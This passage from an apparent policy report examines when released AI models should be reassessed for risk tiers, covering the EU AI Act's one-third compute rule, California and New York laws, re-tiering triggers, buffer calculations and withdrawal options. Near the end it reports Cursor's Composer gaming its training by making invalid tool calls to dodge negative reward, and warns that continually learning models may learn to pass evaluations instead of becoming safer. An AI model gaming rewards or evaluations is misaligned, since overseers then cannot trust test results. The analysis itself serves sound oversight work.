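The substitute figures are usually lower than the real ones, so a company planning a large modification has a reason to ask.

Suppose a company fine-tunes the first model with 0.1% of its original computation:

fine-tuning = 0.001 × 3 × 10^25 = 3 × 10^22 FLOP

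threshold ÷ fine-tuning = 10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^22) ≈ 333

The company could use more than 300 times the compute of such a fine-tuning run before it reached the threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second and costs $4.50 an hour, roughly the rental price in the $36 experiment, the fine-tuning would cost about $94,000 and reaching the threshold would cost about $31 million.

For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the original computation would cost about $3 million, so the well-funded attacker in OpenAI's worst-case test could be above or below that threshold.

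Under the Commission's rules, a company should count nearly all computation that contributes to the capabilities of a model with systemic risk. If it generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100. It does not have to count safety tests, failed experiments, or, in distillation, the computation that trained the teacher model. So a distilled model can gain much of the ability of a teacher trained with much more computation, while its own counted total stays low.

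Better prompts, more attempts, tools and scaffolds use no training compute, so adding them doesn't make anyone a provider under a compute threshold, however much they improve the model.

### The case for a high threshold, and its weakness

The European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that it set the threshold high so that most companies could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. According to the guidelines, the Commission also chose the threshold because it expects a modification above that level to change the model significantly and use a lot of new data, and because it thinks the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would affect systemic risk.

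The threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute in a larger model. Under a fixed limit, a routine change to a large model could exceed the threshold while the same change to a small model fell far below it. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

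The gains from little compute in Davidson and colleagues' survey suggest that fine-tuning far below the threshold can still make a model more dangerous. The Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable measure at present.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because a company that fine-tunes a model to write insurance letters may use as much computation as one that fine-tunes it to break into networks. At 0.1%, the law would cover both, along with many other harmless projects. Capability tests could distinguish them, but a small company would then have to run specialised tests just to learn whether the law applied to it.

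A better defence of the rule is that it decides only who becomes a provider. When a modification is below the threshold, the original provider is still responsible for its own model, and if that model has systemic risk, this includes preparing for fine-tuning by others. This defence doesn't work for models outside the systemic-risk class, whose providers have no duty to assess such risks. At the chip speed assumed above, training gpt-oss-120b took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below 10^25. That rough figure leaves out any computation OpenAI used to generate training data, and the Commission can place a model in the class whatever the total. Still, a capable open-weight model could fall outside the class, and then nobody would have to assess a dangerous modification of it that took little compute.

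### What the new provider has to do

A company whose modification of an ordinary general-purpose model crosses the compute threshold has duties only for that modification. It must document what it changed, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and publish a summary of that data.

The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, so the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and meet all the systemic-risk duties. For the model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that adds 0.9 × 10^25 would normally have no duties as a provider, while one that adds 1.1 × 10^25 would have all of them. This is a sharp cutoff, especially since the Commission accepts estimates of training computation with a 30% margin of error.

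The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Because the one-third rule is only an indicator, the Commission could still argue that a smaller modification had changed a model significantly.

### When the original provider changes its own model

According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the one-third threshold never applies to the original provider. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, partly because developers merge, compress and distil models so often that it is hard to say where one ends and another begins.

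A provider can't avoid its duties by calling an update too small to matter. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must continuously assess and reduce that risk while the model is available.

A model can also enter the systemic-risk class after release. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, puts it on the market and later trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, so the provider must notify the Commission. If another company had done the same extra training, it would not count as a provider under the Commission's indicator, because it would have used less than a third of the original computation. Nobody would then have to notify the Commission, although the resulting model would be the same.

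Fine-tuning through a hosted service can make it unclear who modified the model. The customer chooses the data, but the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission decides case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

Safeguards do not take a model out of the systemic-risk class. A provider can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but not that filters make those capabilities safe. In this respect the EU classifies a model by what its weights can do, so Claude Fable's classifiers would count as a way of managing the risk and would not move Fable to a lower class than Mythos. The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to change over time, so the class depends on how a model compares with others as well as on the harm it could do.

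### The Code of Practice

The Act gives few details of how a provider should assess systemic risk. Most of the details are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies sign the Code voluntarily, as a straightforward way to show that they comply with the Act. A company that does not sign has to show compliance in another way and may face more requests for information.

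Signatories to the Code must define "systemic risk tiers" for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. These are hazard tiers. They must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, signatories must leave a safety margin in case the model's capabilities improve after the assessment, weak elicitation led testers to underestimate them, or people get around the safeguards. The Code does not specify how wide this margin should be.

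To elicit a model's capabilities, testers must use state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and more computation per task. They must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and the tools and software that ordinary customers are expected to use. A developer therefore could not rely on a plain scaffold if it expected customers to use a much better one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about their testing with this standard. It looks for practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and results for several attempts.

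Between full assessments, the company must run lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in advance. The Code suggests basing these on time, training computation, stages of development, the number or type of users, computation per task, or what the model can connect to. METR has published an example company framework that combines these requirements with California's and sets separate trigger points for lighter and full evaluations.

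After release, the company must gather information on what the model can do and how people use it. Suggested methods include bug bounties, user reports, and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums. The company must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. It normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

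Before release, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The table shows what can reopen the assessment.

| What happens | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches a trigger point | Run lighter tests | At the trigger point |
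| The company makes a change that seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable | Reassess the risks and update the report | Before releasing the change |
| New tools, uses, incidents or test methods seriously weaken that case | Reassess the risks and update the report | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| Six months pass, for one of the company's most capable models | Reassess the risks and update the report | Every six months, with exceptions |
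| Twelve months pass | Review the company's whole risk framework | At least once a year |

Suppose researchers publish a scaffold that doubles the hacking success of a model released 18 months ago. Under the Code, this greater capability is a ground for updating the report, even though the weights haven't changed. The Code's examples include additional tools and more computation per task. This is a clear advantage over version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which has no such trigger. The model's developer may keep any parts of the old assessment that still hold.

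But the company must first notice the scaffold and then decide that it has "materially undermined" the earlier conclusion. An 18-month-old model is unlikely to be among the company's most capable, so the six-month deadline would probably not apply to it. Even for its newest models, a company can skip the six-month update if capabilities have not changed since the last report, which may be hard to know without new tests.

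Under one provision, a company can skip parts of the process for a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model" it has already assessed. If the reference model loses that status, the company has six months to find another one or do the skipped work. A discovery about one old model could therefore lead the company to reassess several others.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thinks the chapter would be a large advance on current industry practice if companies adopt it widely. How much the chapter helps with outdated tiers will depend on how the AI Office interprets words such as "materially" and "reasonable".

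### A different test for high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate rule for modifications to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The rule has no compute threshold and applies to finished products rather than the models inside them. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect whether the system meets those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

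A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. Another company becomes the provider if it makes such a modification and the system remains high-risk, or if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

An employer that uses a customer-service chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system because the chatbot's purpose has changed, as with the pressure display in the chemical plant. It does so even though it has trained nothing and is therefore at zero on the Commission's scale for modified models.

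Some systems continue to learn after release. Under the Act, the resulting changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The FDA's change control plans for medical devices work similarly.

The purpose-based test is better at detecting risky new uses, but it depends on someone declaring a purpose, and no company will say that it intends its model to help with a biological attack. The Code therefore focuses on capabilities, which the one-third rule is meant to approximate.

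*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the EU's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

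The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October, Euronews was describing these events as the first test of the rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

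This early enforcement has focused on incidents at large developers, not on companies that modify models. It has also exposed a weakness in how the EU learns of incidents, which matters for outdated tiers. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened complaint channels for the public, businesses that build on general-purpose models, and whistleblowers. Businesses that build their own scaffolds may be among the first to notice that a model can do more than its provider reported.

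Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies that deadline to a model's whole life, so a provider could apparently retrain such a model in 2026 and keep the later deadline, as long as it did not start a new main training run.

### California's vetoed rule on derivatives

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (August 2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer.

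For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that threshold would have been 30% of the original computation, close to the EU's third. Because it was a fixed number, it would have been only 3% for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, while the EU threshold would be 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 11 times higher.

Below the threshold, a modified copy was a "derivative", and the original developer kept some responsibility for it. Derivatives also included unmodified copies, copies changed without fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. Before training, the developer had to write a testing procedure that covered derivatives and explain how it assessed the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning, access to tools or data, and the removal of safeguards. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from posing unreasonable risks of mass casualties or comparable harm.

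The bill thus addressed modifications that use too little computation to meet a threshold, by making developers responsible for other people's changes that they might never see. This would have been hardest on developers who publish their weights. The bill partly limited this responsibility by requiring developers to be able to shut down a derivative only if they controlled it, and by excluding from its definition of critical harm cases where the model had not materially contributed to what the combined software could do.

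Read literally, the definition's fine-tuning clause counted a copy fine-tuned below the compute threshold as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That would have excluded the $94,000 example, unless someone also combined the copy with other software. This may have been a drafting mistake, since the testing procedure had to cover fine-tuning of any size.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

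### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

A year later California enacted a narrower law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which mainly requires developers to publish information. It covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and that total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP therefore exceeds the threshold if its developer later adds 2 × 10^25.

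The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses.

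The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must describe in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. One company could use a fourfold rise in effective compute, and another could use a set of hacking tests. Developers can therefore choose a better measure than computation, but they can also set a threshold that modifications rarely meet. The main checks are that the developer must publish its framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to it.

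The law probably does not cover a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model. To be a "frontier developer", a person must have used, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the 10^26 threshold, which most naturally refers to their own computation. The original developer also does not have to publish a new report when outsiders improve its model, because the duty arises only when the developer releases something.

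New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment added the transparency report, which mirrors California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that large developers must likewise explain how they decide that a model is substantially modified. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

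The original New York law also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It would therefore have covered some small models that had acquired a large model's abilities. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the amended definition mentions only the 10^26 threshold.

| | When does someone else's modification create a new regulated model? | Must the original developer prepare for smaller modifications by others? |
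|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines and Code | Normally above a third of the original training computation | Yes, if the model has systemic risk and the developer follows the Code |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million | Yes, through testing and reasonable care |
| SB 53 | Probably only if the modifier itself uses more than 10^26 FLOP | No specific duty |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in SB 53 | No specific duty |

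SB 1047 would also have required developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in a model's capabilities. SB 53 keeps an annual review of the framework, but a developer can complete it without retesting any released model.

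## What could trigger a new tier assessment

A re-tiering trigger is an event, measurement or date that requires someone to reassess a model's tier. The cases so far suggest six kinds.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Who must notice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Gradual gains from any source, if testers use current tools | Anything that happens between dates | Nobody | Tests of models that may not have changed |
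| An amount of computation | Large training runs, and longer runs per task if the rule counts them | Better prompts, tools and scaffolds, and cheap fine-tuning | Whoever trains or runs the model | Low, since it only requires counting |
| A listed change, such as a new tool, fine-tuning access or the release of weights | The provider's own decisions, before they take effect | Changes that users make, and changes missing from the list | The provider's staff | Moderate, and higher with a longer list |
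| A score on a cheap repeated test | Gains by any route that the testers try | Abilities outside the test, and gains after scores reach the ceiling | Whoever runs the test | Low per test, plus the time lost to false alarms |
| An incident or outside finding | Dangers the developer didn't think to test for | Harm that nobody reports or traces to the model | Users, researchers, victims or journalists | Low to set up, but harm may come first |
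| Departure from a range of changes approved in advance | Unplanned changes, and planned ones that go too far | New techniques that work inside the range | The provider, by monitoring use | High at first, then low |

### Where each trigger works and fails

A scheduled date is the only trigger that works when nobody has noticed a reason to reassess the model, but the schedule has to be definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer's policy 0% for evaluation frequency because it promised tests "on an ongoing basis" without giving an interval. The paper recommends specifying both a fixed interval and a change in effective compute, which Anthropic's policies did until 2026.

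*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) notes that companies' safety frameworks already test models with strong scaffolds, but that reassessment mostly follows a finished training run or a jump in effective compute. The EU's one-third rule is also tied to training, so it too misses increases in the computation users apply to each task. A trigger could instead be based on that computation. If a developer tested a hosted model with 2.5 million tokens per task and customers begin to use 10 million, the provider can see the difference in its own records.

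A list of changes that trigger a new assessment works best for decisions the provider controls, such as opening a fine-tuning service. Scaffolds are harder to list because customers write new ones every day. According to *Audit the Scaffold*, a loop that only samples the same model again has a bounded gain, but one that rewrites its own tools or its breakdown of the task does not. A developer that has already tested many attempts could therefore leave repeated sampling off the list and include scaffolds that redesign themselves.

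Even a complete list of a provider's releases can miss changes that might call for a new assessment. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed an AI agent in commercial use and found that its performance also changed outside the recorded releases. Changes are even harder for outsiders to detect. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one described in its safety evaluation. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. An outsider would have to find out that a model had changed before checking whether a listed change had led to a new assessment.

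A cheap repeated test avoids this problem because it measures the result, whatever caused it. But developers have to update the test and its scaffold as the field advances, because repeating last year's test on an unchanged model with last year's scaffold will produce roughly last year's score. The measurement can also drift. In the deployment that *Reliability of AI Agents* studied, changes in reviewers hid a real improvement in the agent until the researchers adjusted for them. Developers may also train their models to do well on a known test, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret.

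Incidents and outside findings can produce the fastest response, as when the Amazon report led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, gives a company two days to make its first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. An incident or near miss involving a similar model, including a competitor's, can also be a reason to update a risk assessment.

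Contracts can hinder outside findings. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that banned benchmarking, or restricted competitive use in ways that might discourage it. They propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

An approved range works like the FDA's change control plans. For example, a provider might test a hosted model with up to 10 million tokens per task and four named tools, and approve that whole range. It could later raise the customers' limit from 5 million to 8 million tokens without a new assessment, but adding a fifth tool would require one. The test must include all four tools and the full token budget together, because a combination can be more dangerous than each change alone. A customer's new scaffold could still make the model more capable without leaving the range, so the approval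 also needs an expiry date.

### How long a safety buffer lasts

A developer can estimate how far apart its assessments may safely be. Suppose a model would reach the next tier with enhancements worth M times its training computation, and that the available enhancements double in value every d months. After t months they have multiplied the model's effective compute by 2^(t/d), which equals M when:

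t = d × log2(M)

Here log2(M) is the number of doublings it takes to reach M. A factor of 4 is two doublings, so the buffer lasts 12 months if d is 6 and 6 months if d is 3.

The developer needs the result of the next assessment before the buffer runs out, so the longest safe interval is the time the buffer lasts minus the time a full assessment takes. The table gives this interval, in months, for an assessment that takes two months.

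| Factor below the next tier (M) | Gains double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 16 + 6 = 22 |
| 8 | 7 | 16 | 34 |

Any time needed to install stronger safeguards should come off these figures too.

Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold gain per year makes d about 7.6 months. With M = 4, the buffer would last about 15 months and the longest safe interval would be about 13 months. Anthropic's six-month rule was well within that.

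The answer is only as accurate as the estimates of M and d. M usually comes from a test score. In the earlier example, the tier starts at 60%, and each tenfold increase in training computation adds 12 points. A model that scores 52.8% is then a factor of 4 in computation below the tier. If its true score with good elicitation is 3 points higher, the buffer lasts 7 months instead of 12 when d is 6 months.

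The value of d is even harder to know, because it may differ for a particular hazard from the average across ordinary benchmarks. Suppose a developer thinks that 3, 6 and 12 months are equally likely. The average is 7 months, which gives a buffer of 14 months when M is 4. But in two of the three cases, the model would cross into the higher tier sooner, after 6 or 12 months. For a severe hazard, it makes more sense to plan for the shortest plausible value, which here means an interval of 4 months.

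Sudden jumps cause larger errors in the calculation. With M = 4, a tenfold jump like the one Epoch AI estimated for reasoning training would take the model past the threshold at once, and no schedule could prevent it. With M = 16 and d = 6, the buffer would normally last 24 months, but the jump would use up 20 of them. A provider would know if it had given its own hosted model such training, but anyone with enough money and skill could give it to an open-weight model.

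Regularly scheduled assessments still limit how long a jump in capability goes unnoticed. If a jump is equally likely to come at any time, the average wait for the next assessment is half the interval between assessments. If each assessment takes two months, a developer that tests every 10 months would have its result an average of 7 months after the jump, and one that tests every 4 months would have it after an average of 4. A developer that also starts an assessment when somebody publishes an important new technique would not have to wait for the next scheduled date.

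### Published proposals

An early proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), combines several triggers. It recommends repeating a light version of the risk assessment on released models regularly, for example every three months, and before every large update. The repeat assessment should account for new enhancement techniques, which developers would track by reading publications and watching what customers build. The proposal also includes channels for reporting incidents, and the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model quickly.

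A three-month interval would be short enough for every combination in the table except M = 2 and d = 3. This assumes that the light assessment is good enough to show when a full one is needed. Anderljung and colleagues did not define "large updates" and acknowledged that the term needed to be more precise. They also cited a survey of 51 experts in which 97% thought developers should keep evaluating models for dangerous capabilities after release.

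Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the kind of change:

- **Capability trigger:** if a change moves benchmark scores or refusals past a set threshold, or introduces a new dangerous capability, the provider evaluates the model again in full.
- **Drift trigger:** if the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift measurably, the provider updates its documentation.
- **Component trigger:** if the provider changes a part of the system, such as its tools, instructions, filters or computation per task, it discloses the change within a fixed period.

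This spares providers from a full assessment every time they edit an instruction. But a new tool would lead only to a disclosure unless somebody also ran the capability test, so the component trigger should prompt at least a quick version of it. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leave open-weight models to future work.

A threshold must also specify whose abilities matter. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, say that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get from a model in a given time. This suits the buffer calculation because the developer has to state both the attacker and the period. It doesn't resolve the problem of gains that depend on restricted assets, such as classified data on software flaws or pathogens, because only the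 holders of those assets could notice them. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that developers work with national security authorities on testing, though they doubt that results from one set of secret assets would apply to others.

The European Commission's Code already asks companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. If companies made a similar forecast for each released model, outsiders could compare the forecast date with the date of the next assessment.

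Continuous review would remove the gaps between scheduled reviews. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that independent evaluators work inside AI companies continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and investigate serious incidents or material changes as they happen. Where this isn't yet possible, they accept periodic reviews with follow-ups after particular events as an interim measure. They also discuss unannounced reviews, which would be harder for a company to prepare for. The proposal concerns how companies use AI internally, so evaluators would need a wider remit to track what customers can do with older models.

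### Systems that learn during use

All of these proposals are harder to apply if a model keeps learning from its users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gradually gets better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses requests, mostly with good reason, so it learns to refuse less. After six months, its capabilities and safeguards have both changed without anyone deciding to change them.

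The Oxford group wrote in January 2026 that the most advanced models did not yet learn this way at scale. One commercial product, Cursor's coding model Composer, already comes fairly close. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains the model on users' responses. The company collects billions of tokens from these interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it, all in about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the method made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the customer's code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

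Composer still has separate versions, but at that speed there could be more than 1,700 a year, and fully assessing each one would be impossible. Cursor runs tests before each release, which Jackson and colleagues describe as a check for significant regressions, meaning signs that the model has got worse. A hazard tier also needs a test for whether the model has become better at something dangerous.

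Comparing each version only with the previous one would repeat the weakness of the nuclear rule. Suppose a company accepts any update that raises a hacking test score by no more than 0.1 points. After 100 updates, or about three weeks, the score could be 10 points higher even if every update followed the rule. The company should compare each version with the last fully assessed version and start a new assessment when the total change passes a limit, which the Oxford group calls a drift bound.

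Testing can also affect a model that learns from every conversation. The Oxford group warns that such a model might learn to pass evaluations instead of becoming safer. Cursor's Composer model learned to exploit the way its training data was collected. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

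One practical option is to copy the model, stop the copy from learning, and test it. The result would apply to the live version only until that version had drifted too far from the copy. Testing gets more expensive if each customer has a separate version, and Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations. The Oxford group also proposes detailed logs of what a model has learned, and designs that keep the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. It describes these ideas as undeveloped.

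Learning during use also invalidates tests and reviews that other people have done. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of such learning is the loss of certification, not the computing time. Benchmark reports, security reviews and customers' own tests all refer to one fixed set of weights, so a bank that spent months checking a model would have to decide how much to recheck after each change.

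### Responding to a higher tier

A new assessment is useful only if somebody can act on the result. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists restrictions that a developer can place on a hosted model after release. The table pairs some of them with the ways a model might have become more dangerous.

| Source of the added danger | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Many attempts or very long runs | Limit requests or tokens per user |
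| New tools | Restrict which tools the model can call |
| Fine-tuning by customers | Close the fine-tuning service or withdraw particular versions |
| Scaffolds that let the model act alone | Limit its autonomy, shorten its memory or reset long sessions |
| A new ability in one dangerous field | Filter answers in that field, or allow only approved users |
| A danger that narrower limits can't contain | Withdraw the model |

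In one imagined case, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour. Automated agents that used to stall after a few minutes become practical, and a political group uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, whose work an interruption could harm. It keeps the model on the market while it investigates.

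O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on such measures before they are needed. Contracts should permit them, and customers in critical services should have a fallback, such as an older model or human staff. The company should also decide who can order a restriction. Any worker on Toyota's production line could pull a cord to stop it, and an AI company could similarly give several teams the power to pause a model. Restoring a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe should require very strong evidence.

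Withdrawal gets harder as more businesses depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. Companies other than the developer may also offer the model. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. That was a routine retirement, but an emergency withdrawal would have to cover every such service at the same time.

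### When the weights are already public

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because most of these restrictions would be unenforceable.

A higher tier can still have some effect. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, because running a large model requires expensive chips. Together AI and Groq, for example, offer gpt-oss-120b. If a new assessment put that model in the High tier, OpenAI could ask hosting companies to add filters, vet users or stop offering it. These measures would not stop someone who runs the model on their own hardware, but they would make misuse harder for everyone else.

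The new tier would also be a warning to defenders. Companies that make DNA could screen orders more strictly, and software maintainers could prioritize the kinds of flaws the model finds. Goemans and colleagues call for this kind of societal resilience alongside controls on models, since those controls will miss some gains. The warning should describe the danger in enough detail to help defenders without giving attackers instructions.

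Finally, the developer can use what it learns for its next release. If outsiders made a model much more dangerous than its worst-case test predicted, the developer should leave a larger buffer for that release or keep the weights private for longer.

### Moving a model to a lower tier

Tiers can also be too high. A developer may have applied strong safeguards because it couldn't rule out a danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Better tests may later show that the danger was never there, or that an alarming score came from cheating. Keeping the old tier would then block legitimate work for no benefit.

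Anderljung and colleagues describe how a model could move to the lowest of their four categories. A model with no known severe risks but considerable uncertainty would be monitored carefully, with limits on who may receive its weights. After a period such as 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the developer could reclassify it.

Twelve months without new warning signs are reassuring if many skilled people have been trying to get more out of the model. But if gains double every six months, a model that started a factor of 4 below the next tier would reach it in that time. A developer should therefore run a new test with current tools before lowering a model's tier, and should require especially strong evidence if the lower tier would allow it to publish the weights.

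Improved defences could also trigger a new assessment. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a model may become less risky as society gets better at managing the dangers. They would also count a capability as dangerous only if the model adds significantly to what people could do without it. But that criterion concerns marginal risk, which should affect release decisions and not the tier.

The European Commission's Code makes limited use of marginal risk. A company need not apply the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption covers only those security measures, so the company must still assess the model's risks.

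### Costs and competing priorities

A company could run a light test on each released model every quarter and repeat the full assessment only for models whose results had changed. This would take much less of its specialists' time than regularly repeating the full assessment for every model. Suppose the company has ten models and a full assessment occupies its team for a month. Fully assessing each model twice a year would take 20 months of the team's time. If the light test takes two working days, running it on every model each quarter would take 80 working days a year, or about four months.

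Light tests produce false alarms. If the company tested 20 models every month and 5% of the tests gave a false alarm, staff would have to investigate about 12 a year. If two models really had crossed a threshold, only 2 of the 14 alarms would be genuine, and staff might start to assume that each new alarm was false. O'Brien and colleagues describe this "alert fatigue" as a known problem in cybersecurity, where overload also contributes to burnout. Repeating the test with fresh questions after each alarm, before calling in experts, would cut the 12 false alarms to fewer than one a year if the errors were independent. It would also sometimes dismiss a real alarm, so the company may prefer to accept more false alarms for the most severe hazards.

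Small developers can't easily maintain a testing team. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter say they assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warn that hundreds of models could exceed the EU's computation threshold within a few years. The Code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for support. Cutting paperwork is easier to justify than skipping tests, because a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of the company that made it. Shared tests and outside evaluators would spread the cost.

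Testing old models takes time away from testing new ones, which are usually more capable, and this is a good reason to test the newest model first. But age is a poor guide to which models can be ignored. Goemans and colleagues cite a method of combining many answers that let Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. Reasons to test an old model early include weak safeguards, access to fine-tuning, and a running cost low enough that users can afford thousands of attempts.
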